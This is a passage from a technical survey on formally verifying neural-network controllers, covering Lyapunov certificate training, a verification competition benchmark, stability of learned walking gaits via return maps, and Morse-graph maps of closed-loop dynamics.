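Yang and colleagues removed the solver from training in 2024. Their search starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, keeping it inside the box. This needs only gradients, so a GPU can process a large batch in every round. The search can miss violations, so a verifier still has to check the result, but only after training. This check is quick on small systems, taking 33 seconds for the pendulum after about 8 minutes of training. Training took no longer for the two quadrotors, but verification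 took hours.

### Training on bounds instead of single states

A controller and V can satisfy the condition everywhere and still be very slow to verify. In the one-variable loop with κ = 0, for example, V only has to decrease, and it does so at every state in [0.3, 0.4]. A counterexample search therefore finds nothing there, and training has nothing to correct. But a verifier that uses naive interval arithmetic still has to split the interval to prove the decrease, as in the earlier calculation. With six or eight variables, it may need millions of splits.

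Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the bound itself. Their method, CT-BaB, uses the same kind of linear bound propagation as the verifier α,β-CROWN. Every step of that calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the controller and V to lower the bound. It works as follows:

1. Cut B into a grid, usually of tens of thousands of boxes.
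2. For each box, compute an upper bound on g and penalize it unless it is below zero by a small margin. Run a short gradient search in the same box and penalize any violation it finds, with a much smaller weight.
3. After each pass through the boxes, cut every box whose bound is still positive in half. Try the cut along each variable and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
4. When training has converged, load the final boxes into α,β-CROWN, which splits the remaining unproved ones further.

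Splitting only the difficult boxes avoids much of the work of a fine grid. In the one-variable example, again with κ = 0, halving [0.3, 0.4] lowers the worst interval bound on the change in V from 0.0544 to 0.0219. For the six-variable quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training, and at the end 95.6 percent of them needed no further splitting.

To keep the region from shrinking, CT-BaB draws random states from B and penalizes high values of V whenever too few of those states have V below ρ. Random sampling removes the need for the separate controller, a linear quadratic regulator, that Yang and colleagues used to help choose their states.

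The table compares certified volumes and verification times with those of the 2024 method. The units of volume differ between systems, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Closed loop | State variables | 2024 volume | 2024 time | CT-BaB volume | CT-BaB time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 33 s | 505 | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | 187 | 25 s | 458 | 2.2 s |
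| Path tracking | 2 | 18.3 | 39 s | 20.8 | 3.0 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | – | 1.35 | 2.7 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | – | 47.0 | 16 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 1.1 h | 54.4 | 49 s |
| Quadrotor with distance sensor | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 h |

For the six-variable quadrotor, verification is 80 times faster and the region is 16 times larger. For the eight-variable version, verification is 11 times faster and the region is 164 times larger. Part of the saving comes from moving work from verification into training. With training included, CT-BaB takes 1.5 hours for the six-variable quadrotor, slightly more than the 2024 method's 1.24 hours, and 2.8 hours for the eight-variable version, compared with 9 hours for the 2024 method. Reusing the training boxes was essential for the eight-variable version, because α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours when it started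 from the undivided box.

In many dimensions, a large gain in volume also means a much smaller gain in width. A 16-fold gain in six dimensions makes the region about 1.6 times as wide in each direction, and a 164-fold gain in eight dimensions makes it about 1.9 times as wide. The six-variable region fills 1 percent of its box, and the eight-variable region fills about 0.1 percent.

Each controller has only 8 neurons per hidden layer, and V is quadratic for every system in the table with four or more state variables. The deep pendulum network that Cyranka and colleagues tested is far larger, so these results are no evidence that joint training would produce a verifiable controller of that size.

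### A benchmark for verifiers

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers every year on rented machines of equal cost. Its benchmark LSNC-ReLU uses a controller and a V trained with CT-BaB for the six-variable quadrotor. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network so that verifiers do not have to handle sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies to that approximation of the quadrotor. In each task, the verifier must prove the Lyapunov condition on a random ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, or find a violation there.

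At the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team introduced a technique that removes parts of a box that cannot contain a violation and tightens the bounds on the rest. According to the team's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the technique cuts the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

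In 2026 the benchmark had 80 tasks, with an average limit of roughly half a minute each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results:

| Tool | Proofs | Violations found | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 8 |
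| Agate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other eight tools in the competition solved none of the tasks. Agate received eight penalties for invalid counterexamples, which its developer attributes to a late bug. Four tools could find violations, but only two could prove anything, even for a closed loop with only 275 parameters. One of those two, Vibecheck, is largely the work of Claude Code, an AI coding agent that a team at Stony Brook University used to build it in two months. Vibecheck received no penalties on any benchmark in the competition.

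### Zubov's theorem

CT-BaB cannot certify any state outside the box B, which the engineer chooses before training. For the strong-motor pendulum, the certified region already fills 88 percent of B, so certifying the whole box would enlarge the region only slightly. Choosing a better box requires some idea of where the region of attraction ends.

Zubov's theorem describes that edge exactly. Put the target at zero and write the closed loop as x' = f(x). Let A be a region around the target, and suppose that a continuously differentiable function W on A satisfies three conditions:

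- W(0) = 0, and W is between 0 and 1 at every other state in A.
- W approaches 1 towards the edge of A and far from the target.
- ∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)), where Ψ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.

Then the target is asymptotically stable and A is its entire region of attraction. An ordinary Lyapunov function usually proves convergence from only part of that region.

For example, a trajectory of x' = −x + x³ converges to zero if and only if it starts with |x| < 1. Let W = x². Its rate of change is 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is Zubov's equation with Ψ = 2x². W reaches 1 at x = ±1, the boundary of the region of convergence.

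The equation works because it makes 1 − W grow at the relative rate Ψ along a trajectory. If the trajectory converges, 1 − W ends at 1, so

−ln(1 − W(x₀)) = ∫ Ψ(x(t)) dt

with the integral taken over all future time. A finite integral means that W(x₀) is below 1. Towards the edge of the region, trajectories take longer and longer to reach the target or travel farther and farther away, the integral grows without limit, and W approaches 1.

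### Choosing training states and enlarging the box

*Two-Stage Learning* applies this to continuous-time systems. The first stage trains the controller and a network V with values between 0 and 1, and pushes V towards a solution of Zubov's equation. The second stage is an ordinary CEGIS loop that removes the remaining violations.

The choice of training states matters because the region of attraction can be a tiny part of the box. For the cart-pole, the final region fills less than 1 percent of the box, so random sampling would almost always pick states outside the region. Training only on those states tends to shrink the region, while using only states inside it does nothing to expand it. The method therefore uses a gradient search on V to collect one batch of states inside the current estimate of the region and another where V is close to 1.

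It also needs target values for V. One solution of Zubov's equation is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖^p dt)

for positive constants a and p, but computing the integral would mean simulating every training state until it converged. The method simulates only up to a short time T and lets the current network estimate the rest:

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀ᵀ ‖x(t)‖^p dt + tanh⁻¹ W(x(T)))

Even T = 0.01 seconds helps. Reinforcement learning algorithms train value networks in much the same way, by adding the cost of the next few steps to the network's estimate of the remaining cost.

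The box starts small. From time to time, the method simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and resizes the box to include the farthest states that the converging trajectories reach. It then enlarges the box a little more so that the region can grow even when trajectories move straight toward the target.

In a comparison with five random seeds per system, the method succeeded in every run on six benchmarks with two state variables, and every result was formally proved. Its regions were 2.3 to 6 times as large as those from the 2024 method or CT-BaB, whichever did better. For the strong-motor pendulum, the average area was 2,947, while the entire box that CT-BaB uses has an area of 576. Some of this extra area may have little practical value, because the model treats angles a full turn apart as different states. A region that spans several turns therefore includes the same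 rod position more than once, and a rod that starts upright at θ = 2π still has to rotate a full turn back to θ = 0.

On the cart-pole, the region's average volume was 306. CT-BaB succeeded with only one seed in five and certified a volume of 0.93. The larger region took about 21 hours to verify. Verification is also harder in continuous time because V' = ∇V · f contains many products, which linear bounds approximate poorly. For the two-variable systems, verification took 3 to 4 seconds, while the solver dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours.

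Both stages were necessary. On the cart-pole, training failed in every run without the first stage, and in every run that used random sampling instead of Zubov-guided sampling. Without the second stage, every controller passed a test with simulated trajectories, but a gradient search found violations of the Lyapunov condition every time, so V was not a valid certificate.

### More state variables, weaker evidence

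The largest regions in *Two-Stage Learning* lack formal proofs of convergence. For the six-variable quadrotor, the average volume is 6.6 million, compared with 45 for CT-BaB in the same comparison, so the region is about seven times as wide in each direction. The evidence for convergence in this region is that a strong gradient search found no violations. The verifier did prove, in 58 hours, that one sublevel set of V is forward invariant. The proof checked only a thin shell at the edge of the set, so it shows that trajectories stay inside but not that they converge.

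The evidence is weaker still for a twelve-variable quadrotor. More than a million simulated trajectories all converged, so we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in a million starting states drawn the same way would fail. But longer gradient searches often still found states where the Lyapunov function V does not decrease, so V does not prove that the controller stabilizes the quadrotor from the whole region, though the controller may well do so.

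Much of this is because covering a region at a given resolution takes many more boxes as the number of variables grows. A grid of 50,000 boxes divides each variable's range into about 220 parts with two variables, about six with six variables, and fewer than four with eight. The work left after CT-BaB's training also grows. α,β-CROWN examined 12 boxes for the strong-motor pendulum, about 18,000 for the cart-pole, 154 million for the six-variable quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the eight-variable one.

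That eight-variable quadrotor is the largest of these systems with a complete formal proof of convergence. Four of its variables are the aircraft's height, its tilt and how fast each is changing. The other four are the errors in a second network's estimates of those quantities from the distance sensor's readings. Counting only the variables that describe the machine itself, the largest proofs cover six, for the other quadrotor and the vertical take-off aircraft.

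## Judging controllers that repeat a motion

The certificates in the last two sections prove convergence to a single state, which is the wrong requirement for a robot that should keep walking. As explained earlier, a function V that decreases everywhere except at one state rules out periodic orbits, so every gait would fail this test. For walking, hopping or stirring, the target has to be the whole periodic orbit.

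### Why phase errors may remain

Orbital stability uses the distance from the state to the nearest point of the orbit, so it does not depend on phase, which is how far along the orbit the state is.

A controller that depends only on the robot's state cannot correct an error in phase. If x*(t) is a solution of the closed loop, so is x*(t + s), the same motion shifted s seconds earlier. A shove can therefore leave a walking robot permanently half a step behind. To remove the error, the controller needs a timing reference, such as a clock, which then becomes part of the closed loop's state.

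A standard example, in polar coordinates, is

r' = r(1 − r²), θ' = 1

Every trajectory except the one at the centre converges to the circle r = 1 and goes round it once every 2π seconds. Two trajectories that start at different angles keep the same difference in angle forever. If the second equation is θ' = r² instead, a disturbance to the radius also changes the phase. A trajectory that starts at r = 0.5 turns more slowly as it approaches the circle. Its radius recovers, but it ends up permanently 0.69 radians, or 11 percent of a cycle, behind a trajectory that started on the circle at the same angle.

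### The return map

The standard test looks at the motion only once per cycle:

1. Choose a section, a surface that the orbit crosses once per cycle at an angle. For a walking robot, this can be the set of states in which the left foot touches down.
2. Build the Poincaré return map P. Start from a state on the section, simulate until the next crossing in the same direction, and record the new state.
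3. Find the fixed point x* = P(x*), which is where the orbit crosses the section.
4. Linearise P at x* and compute the eigenvalues, which are the orbit's multipliers. As with the simulator orbits earlier, moduli all below one mean asymptotic stability.

In continuous time, a displacement along the orbit is unchanged after a full cycle, so it has a multiplier of exactly one. Restricting the test to a section removes this multiplier, which represents only the harmless phase error.

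For the example, take the half-line θ = 0 as the section. Each return takes 2π seconds, and solving the equation for r gives

P(r) = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)e^(−4π))

The fixed point is r = 1. Close to it, an error δ in the radius obeys δ' ≈ −2δ, so one cycle multiplies the error by e^(−4π), about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. This is the only multiplier, and it is less than 1, so the circle is asymptotically stable. A trajectory that starts at r = 0.5 reaches r = 0.999995 after one cycle. One that starts at r = 0.001 reaches only 0.47, because the multiplier describes only the motion near the circle.

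A robot's return map has no formula, but an engineer can estimate its derivatives in simulation by slightly disturbing each coordinate on the section in turn, simulating one stride, and dividing the change in the result by the size of the disturbance. The simulator has to locate the crossing precisely, because overshooting touchdown by a millimetre may cause an error as large as the effect of the disturbance. A walking robot never returns to the same place on the floor, so the state has to leave out its position or measure it from the standing foot.

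### A Lyapunov function for the distance from the orbit

A Lyapunov function for an orbit is zero all along the loop and positive elsewhere. For the circle,

V = (r² − 1)², with V' = −4r²V

V falls everywhere except on the circle and at the centre. For any level ρ below 1, the states with V < ρ form a ring around the circle, and every trajectory that starts in the ring converges to the circle. Near the circle, V shrinks like e^(−4t), or by a factor of e^(−8π) per cycle. This factor is the square of the multiplier because V is roughly proportional to the squared distance from the circle.

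The centre is an equilibrium, so it is outside the loop's region of attraction. Changing the controller would not remove such exceptions, because a loop has a hole and, by the topological fact used earlier, its region of attraction must have one too. The best possible result in the plane is therefore almost global.

*Learning to Move in Rhythm* (2025) builds this result into a learned motion policy. The policy uses invertible encoders, which can bend a simple stable loop into a demonstrated motion while keeping it stable. With any choice of weights, the policy converges to the learned loop from almost every starting point. Ordinary networks traced image contours slightly better when started near the demonstration, but much worse when started far from it. The method also made a turtle robot swim. However, the guarantee holds for all weights without using a model of the robot, so it can cover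 only the motion the policy commands, not how the robot's body responds in water.

### What a footfall adds

When a foot lands, it has to stop almost at once, so the robot's velocities jump while its posture stays the same. Engineers model this as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden changes:

x' = f(x, π(x)) between impacts
x⁺ = Δ(x⁻) at an impact

Here x⁻ and x⁺ are the states just before and just after the impact, and Δ is the reset map. The return map includes both the continuous motion and the reset. *HALO* (Werner, Esteban and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem that justifies the test for walking. If the closed loop and the reset map are continuously differentiable, and a reset never puts the robot straight into another impact, the orbit is stable exactly when the fixed point of the return map is stable.

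The rimless wheel, one of the test cases in *Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles of Walking Robots* (2010), is simple enough to work out by hand. It is a hub with bare spokes that rolls downhill from spoke to spoke, much like a person walking with stiff legs. Let 2α be the angle between neighbouring spokes, γ the slope, ℓ the length of a spoke, g the strength of gravity and ω_k the speed of rotation just after the k-th impact. If all the mass is in the hub, then

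ω_{k+1}² = cos²(2α) (ω_k² + 4(g/ℓ) sin α sin γ)

The wheel gains energy as it rolls downhill and loses some at each impact. With eight spokes of length 1, gravity set to 10 and a slope of 0.08 radians, the angular speed just after each impact follows ω_{k+1}² = 0.5ω_k² + 0.61. The fixed point is 1.106 radians per second and the multiplier is 0.5, so less than 1 percent of a small error remains after seven impacts.

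But the hub also has to get over each new spoke, which takes a speed of at least 0.985. A single shove that removes 11 percent of the wheel's speed just after an impact makes the wheel rock back and come to rest on two spokes. We can't tell this from the multiplier, so judging a gait also requires an estimate of its region of attraction.

With four legs, the order of the impacts matters too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* that each foot is either on the ground or off it, which gives 16 combinations at every moment and up to 16^k sequences over k time steps. The return map follows only the sequence that occurs, but its linearisation assumes that nearby trajectories have the same sequence. In an exact trot, two diagonally opposite feet land at the same time, so even a tiny disturbance can make either one land first. The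 return map can then have a kink at the fixed point, and, as with the kinked equilibria discussed earlier, passing the eigenvalue test on each side may not guarantee stability.

### Regions of attraction for gaits

*Transverse Dynamics and Regions of Stability for Nonlinear Hybrid Limit Cycles* (2010) extends the idea of the ring to robots. It describes the state by its position along the orbit and its displacement across the orbit, then linearises how that displacement changes over time. The linearised model gives an initial quadratic V, and a sum-of-squares search improves V to certify as large a tube around the orbit as possible. Engineers have applied the method to the compass gait, a two-legged walker with four state variables and no formula for its region of attraction.

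The size of the certified tube depends on the coordinates chosen across the orbit, a limitation that *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability* (2022) points out. Reachability methods work backwards in time to find the states from which the robot ends up near its gait. They can find larger regions, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues, 2026) says that sum-of-squares methods are typically limited to fewer than ten variables.

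Madabushi's group instead follows an ellipsoid of states through one step of a simplified planar walker. Their program computes an outer bound on where these states can go, continues until every trajectory has reached the ground, and applies the reset map to every possible impact. If all the resulting states are inside the original ellipsoid, the tube swept out during the step is forward invariant, meaning that a walker in the tube stays there. They also use the size of the tube to tune the walker's tracking controller. They leave open whether the trajectories in the tube converge to the gait, so the walker could in principle settle into a different gait inside it.

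### From a reduced model to the full robot

A humanoid has far too many state variables for these methods, so engineers often analyse a simpler model. Esteban, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Control Perspective on Legged Locomotion*, prove when the result carries over. They model walking as an inverted pendulum that chooses a step length at each footfall. If the pendulum's gait is exponentially stable, if the robot's motors pull its joints fast enough towards the matching posture, and if the mismatch d between the two return maps is small enough, then the full model satisfies

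‖x_k − x*‖ ≤ Mα^k ‖x_0 − x*‖ + γ(‖d‖)

where M > 0, α is between 0 and 1, and γ(‖d‖) shrinks to zero with the largest mismatch. The robot's state therefore ends up near the gait, and how near depends on the quality of the pendulum model.

The proof assumes unlimited torque. Esteban and colleagues found that the mismatch was small in a simulation of a five-link biped walking at 1 metre per second, but they did not prove a bound on it. The controller was also designed by hand, so the same conditions would need to be checked again for a learned one.

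In HALO, Werner and colleagues learn the reduced model from data. Their largest test uses a Unitree G1 humanoid walking under a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They simulated about 108,000 training sequences of eight footfalls each and recorded 59 numbers at every footfall. One network compresses these to 12 numbers, z, a second predicts z at the next footfall, and a third reconstructs the full state.

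The second network is a learned return map. Werner and colleagues linearise it at its fixed point, shifted to zero, to get a matrix Q, and solve

QᵀPQ − P + I = 0

for the matrix P of a quadratic function V = zᵀPz. They then sample states to estimate the largest ellipsoid in which V does not rise under the learned map. Finally, they reconstruct 2,000 full states from this ellipsoid and simulate the robot from each one.

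The robot stayed above a height threshold for the whole 150-step simulation from about 99.9 percent of these starts, compared with 75.6 percent of starts on a grid over a surrounding cube in the 12 coordinates. In 12 dimensions, an ellipsoid fills at most 0.03 percent of a cube as wide as its longest axis. So the comparison mostly shows that starts near the gait are safer, and the high success rate in the cube suggests that the robot stays up from a region much larger than the ellipsoid.

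The test also checks only that the robot stays above a height threshold, not that it converges to the intended gait. All the starting states come from the reconstruction network, so they lie on a 12-dimensional surface, and a real shove would almost always push the robot off it. The theorem that transfers stability to the full robot also applies only on such a surface, and only if the compression loses no information there. Convergence towards the surface remains an assumption.

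The policy also receives a gait clock and its own previous action, which are not among the 59 numbers. Two footfalls with the same recorded state can therefore lead to different next steps, so the learned return map is at best approximate.

### Gaits learned from demonstrations and rewards

A policy can reproduce a gait perfectly and still make it unstable, because stability depends on how the action changes when the state moves off the orbit. For example, the equations r' = r(1 − r²) and r' = r(r² − 1) give the same motion on the circle r = 1. But the multiplier, the factor by which a small deviation from the circle is scaled over one cycle, is 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the first equation and about 287,000 for the second.

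Zhang and colleagues use this idea to train walking policies for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, from at most two five-second demonstrations per task. Ordinary imitation trains the network to match the expert's action at each recorded state. Their method also compares how the expert's action and the network's last hidden layer change between nearby states. It penalizes the network when similar changes in the expert's action come with hidden-layer changes in different directions.

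Both methods quickly reached similar errors on the recorded actions. The real robot failed to walk with ordinary imitation, but with the new method it walked forwards and sideways on flat ground, and backwards on grass after an indoor demonstration. In simulation, the new method matched the expert with one demonstration or less.

Zhang's team gives a plausible but incomplete explanation for why so little data was needed. Near the gait, the policy only has to learn a linear correction, so the data required depends on the size of that correction and not on the size of the network. But their bound also requires demonstrations that vary in every relevant direction. The robot has 36 state variables, so a section has 35 directions. Even at three strides per second, two demonstrations cross the section only 30 times, which is fewer than the number of directions. Demonstrations from an expert that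 followed its orbit exactly would contain no corrections. The team reports no multipliers for the trained policies, so the evidence for stability is that the robot walked.

Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025), in *CLF-RL*, put the stability requirement into the reward. A simple model or an offline optimization supplies a reference gait, and V = ηᵀPη measures the error η in 21 quantities, such as the position of the swinging foot, and in their rates of change. The reward is high when V is small, and a second term penalizes the policy whenever V falls more slowly than

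V' = −λV

An ordinary tracking reward gives two states with the same error the same score, even if one is approaching the reference and the other is moving away. The added term scores them differently, and in simulation it helped the robot hold its commanded speed more closely.

The team tested the policies on a real G1 wearing a weighted backpack. A policy trained with V walked almost the same with an extra 3.55 kilograms as without it. A baseline with a hand-tuned reward drifted off course at that weight and hit a table. The policy trained with V also walked a quarter of a mile outdoors, over paving and gentle ramps, without failing.

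These tests do not prove that V falls from one step to the next. V was built as if the motors could set the acceleration of each error directly, and a footfall can make V jump. If a footfall multiplies V by up to five and a step takes 0.4 seconds, as in these gaits, V has to fall at a rate λ above 4 per second to end the step no higher than it began. The follow-up, *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proves stability only for an equilibrium with no impacts, and again relies on demonstrations for humanoid walking.

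None of this work proves that a learned gait is stable on a full robot:

| Work | Proved | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Madabushi and colleagues | A simplified walker stays in a tube around its gait | – |
| Esteban and colleagues | A full model stays near its gait if the reduced model is accurate enough | Small mismatch for a simulated biped |
| Werner and colleagues | Stability carries over on an invariant surface if compression is perfect | A simulated humanoid stays up from 99.9 percent of sampled starts |
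| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing about the trained policy | A real quadruped walks |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing about the trained policy | A real humanoid walks with added weight |

### Stable motions that fail the task

Even a complete proof of orbital stability would not have ruled out the collision with the table. A return map that leaves out the robot's position and heading can show a stable gait while the robot walks in the wrong direction. If the path matters, the engineer has to include the robot's distance from it in the state and require that distance to converge to zero too.

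A gait can also settle into a limp, in which the robot alternates between a long step and a short one. This may happen if a multiplier drops below −1, because a small error then changes sign and grows at every step. The limp is a fixed point of the return map P applied twice, but not of P itself. It can be stable, so the robot can return to the limp after a push.

Reinforcement learning can make the robot avoid the intended orbit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion*, trained a simulated quadcopter with a springy leg to hop. When they rewarded it for being close to a target height, it hovered there and never touched the ground. This controller would have passed a test for convergence to the target height.

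They replaced the height in the reward with

E = z + v²/(2g)

where z is the height and v the vertical speed. Without air resistance or thrust, E stays constant during a jump and equals the height at the top. Hovering at the target height also gives exactly the right E, however, so this term alone does not favour hopping. Two further terms do, by rewarding upward thrust while the robot is rising and penalizing wasted electrical power.

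With all three terms, the quadcopter hopped and used an average of 3.32 watts. Without the energy term, it flew continuously and used 18.59 watts. Without the power penalty, it used 12.7 watts. Chen and colleagues support their claim of orbital stability with plots of simulated trajectories that form a closed loop, but they report no multipliers. The top of each hop is also consistently about 5 centimetres off target.

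Stirring has the same trap. If a cylindrical vessel turns at a constant speed, the liquid eventually turns with it like a solid block and doesn't mix. This steady rotation is stable and useless. Shimizu, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of fluid mixing by reinforcement learning using limit cycles*, avoid it by restricting what the algorithm can learn. The vessel's speed v follows

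x' = ωx_v, with x_v = v
v' = −ωx + ωμv(v₀² − v²)

as long as |v| is at most v₀, and a different rule pulls v back if it exceeds that limit. Differentiating the second equation turns it into a van der Pol oscillator. For all positive ω and μ, the system has a single stable limit cycle, so learning can change the rhythm but can't make the vessel stop reversing or spin out of control.

After about 5,000 simulated episodes, the learned cycle lasted 3.64 seconds. The liquid takes about 3.4 seconds to start turning as a block, so the vessel reverses before that happens. The best result in a separate sweep over ω and μ was close to the learned cycle. The guarantee covers only the vessel's motion, and the evidence for better mixing comes from simulation.

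The remaining failure is a fall, which small disturbances can cause by adding up. The rimless wheel keeps rolling after a single loss of 0.08 radians per second, since its margin is 0.12. If it loses that much after every impact, it recovers only part of the speed before the next loss and stalls after the third. A walking test with one push per trial would not reveal this, so a robot meant for rough ground needs tests with a disturbance at every step.

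## Mapping every long-run behaviour of a closed loop

Lyapunov certificates and return maps start from a target behaviour chosen in advance, and searches for bad initial states find failures one at a time. An engineer who has used these methods may still not know what else the closed loop can settle into, or which initial states lead there. Finding out requires a map of the whole state space.

### Recurrence and one-way flow

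Charles Conley proved that such a map exists for any continuous system on a closed and bounded state space. His theorem splits the states into two kinds. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Equilibria, periodic orbits and chaotic motion all consist of chain recurrent states. The flow through all other states is one-way, so the system cannot return to them if the nudges are small enough.

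Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow (2025), in *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning*, state the theorem in terms of attractors. Each attractor A has a dual repeller A*, the states of the long-run dynamics whose trajectories never approach A. The chain recurrent set is

CR = the intersection of (A ∪ A*) over all attractors A

A state in neither A nor A* is on its way from one to the other, so it cannot recur.

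A complete Lyapunov function describes the one-way flow across the whole state space. It stays constant on each recurrent part and falls along trajectories everywhere else. An ordinary Lyapunov function covers only the region around one target.

For the swing-up controller with a target energy of 16, the function V = ½(E − 16)² from the earlier stability proof is also a complete Lyapunov function. V is 480.5 when the rod hangs at rest, 0.5 when it stands at rest, and zero on the two steady rotations, one in each direction. V decreases along every other trajectory, so the rod can settle only into these four behaviours. The two rest states are unstable, and almost every starting state leads to one of the rotations.

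### Building the map from cells

Nobody has a formula like this for a typical neural network controller, but a computer can approximate the map with a grid. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, apply the idea to robots:

1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. Simulate the closed loop for a fixed time from every corner of every cell. Around each end state, draw a ball of radius Ld/2, where d is the cell's diameter and L is the most that the simulated motion can stretch the distance between two states. Draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that a ball touches.
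3. Find the strongly connected groups, in which arrows lead from every cell to every other and back. A single cell counts if it has an arrow to itself.
4. Order the groups by which can reach which. This ordering is the Morse graph. A group that cannot reach any other contains an attractor.
5. Assign a cell to an attractor's basin if its arrows lead to that attractor's group and to no other group.

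Every state in a cell is within d/2 of a corner, so the balls cover everywhere the cell's states can go. If L is large enough, every periodic orbit in the mapped region therefore lies inside one of the groups, including orbits that a search by simulation would miss. Engineers usually have only an estimate of L, and if it is too low, arrows may be missing and the guarantee fails.

### A loop in six cells

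Take the one-variable loop used earlier,

x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(0.7x, ±0.1)

and add an end stop at x = 1.2. The wanted attractor is x = 0 and the unwanted one is the end stop. The boundary between their basins is the unstable equilibrium at 0.5. Divide the range from 0 to 1.2 into six cells, and treat eight steps of the loop as one move. Larger states always stay ahead of smaller ones or draw level at the stop, so the two ends of a cell give its exact range after the move:

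| Cell | Start | After eight steps | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.001 | A |
| B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.001 to 0.071 | A |
| C | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.071 to 0.930 | A, B, C, D, E |
| D | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.930 to 1.2 | E, F |
| E | 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.2 | F |
| F | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.2 | F |

Cells A, C and F have arrows to themselves, so each forms its own group. C can reach both A and F, neither of which can reach any other cell. The wanted basin is A and B, the unwanted basin is D, E and F, and C is undecided.

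If each move were only one step, B would also have an arrow to itself, because a state at 0.4 would move only to 0.38, which is still in B. This slow motion would look like recurrence, so B would no longer be counted in the wanted basin.

The table uses exact ranges, which a robot simulation cannot supply. With the ball rule, L is 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, and each ball has a radius of 0.43, more than two cell widths. All six cells then merge into one group, so the map is useless. With 24 cells the radius is 0.11, and the ball rule puts 0 to 0.45 in the wanted basin and 0.55 to 1.2 in the unwanted one. The quadratic certificate in the earlier section reached 0.488, but it did not show where the other starts go.

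A group may contain no real recurrence, as with B under one-step moves. The Conley index, an algebraic summary of how the map acts on the pieces and holes of a region, can sometimes settle the question. A non-trivial index proves that some trajectory stays in the region forever. *A Homological Approach to Dynamics* (2026) uses the index to prove that one region contains an orbit of period 3 for a range of parameter values. A trivial index leaves the question open, because a real equilibrium can have one. Gameiro and colleagues give an example that attracts states on one side and repels them on the other. If a group disappears when the grid is refined, it was an artefact of the coarse cells.

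### Maps of robot controllers

Vieira's group tested the method on simulated systems with two to four state variables. For a pendulum policy trained by reinforcement learning, the map found 98.5 percent of the true basin, compared with 30 percent for a method that learns a Lyapunov function. It failed completely once, for a linear controller driving a car that cannot reverse, where it put 74 percent of the state space into a single attractor and found none of the basin. This is the same failure as the six merged cells, and the remedy is a finer grid.

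The map can also help with design. When the group raised the torque limit of a pendulum from 0.637 to 0.736, an unwanted attractor merged with an unstable equilibrium and both vanished. For the same forward-only car under a different hand-designed controller, the map showed which starting states the controller failed from. The group added a second controller that drives the car from those states into the region where the first one works, and together the two controllers covered the whole state space.

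A grid needs a lot of simulation. Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees*, reduce it by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state with error bars, and building the map from the model. The table gives the share of the true basin found and the number of simulation steps:

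| Closed loop | State variables | Direct map | With Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, linear controller | 2 | 97%, 6.6 million | 91%, 120,000 |
| Forward-only car, learned policy | 3 | 100%, 520 million | 100%, 10,000 |
| Lunar lander | 3 | 100%, 1 million | 79%, 300,000 |
| Two-link arm, linear controller | 4 | 96%, 1.1 billion | 100%, 100,000 |

The maps that take less computation can wrongly include starting states that lead to failure. For the lunar lander, these states made up between 1 and 22 percent of the state space. For the pendulum, the first map wrongly included 2 percent, and 900 more short runs near and inside the basin removed the error.

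The pendulum's final map has a stated confidence of 95 percent, but this applies to each cell's centre separately, not to the basin as a whole. It also holds only if the closed loop behaves like a typical sample from the statistical model. On a grid of 10,000 cells, up to 500 centres could be expected to fall outside their error bars.

### Compressing the state first

Dividing each of a humanoid's 67 state variables into ten intervals would produce 10⁶⁷ cells. In *MORALS*, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) instead train one network to compress the state to two numbers and another to predict how those numbers change. They then build the Morse graph in the compressed space. They tested the method on simulated data from the humanoid, which had to stand up, and on real data from a three-fingered robot hand with 96 state variables, which had to push a cube.

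The training data consisted of 1,000 trajectories for the humanoid and 3,072 for the hand. The success rate among starts that the map placed in the wanted basin was 91 percent for the humanoid and 90 percent for the hand.

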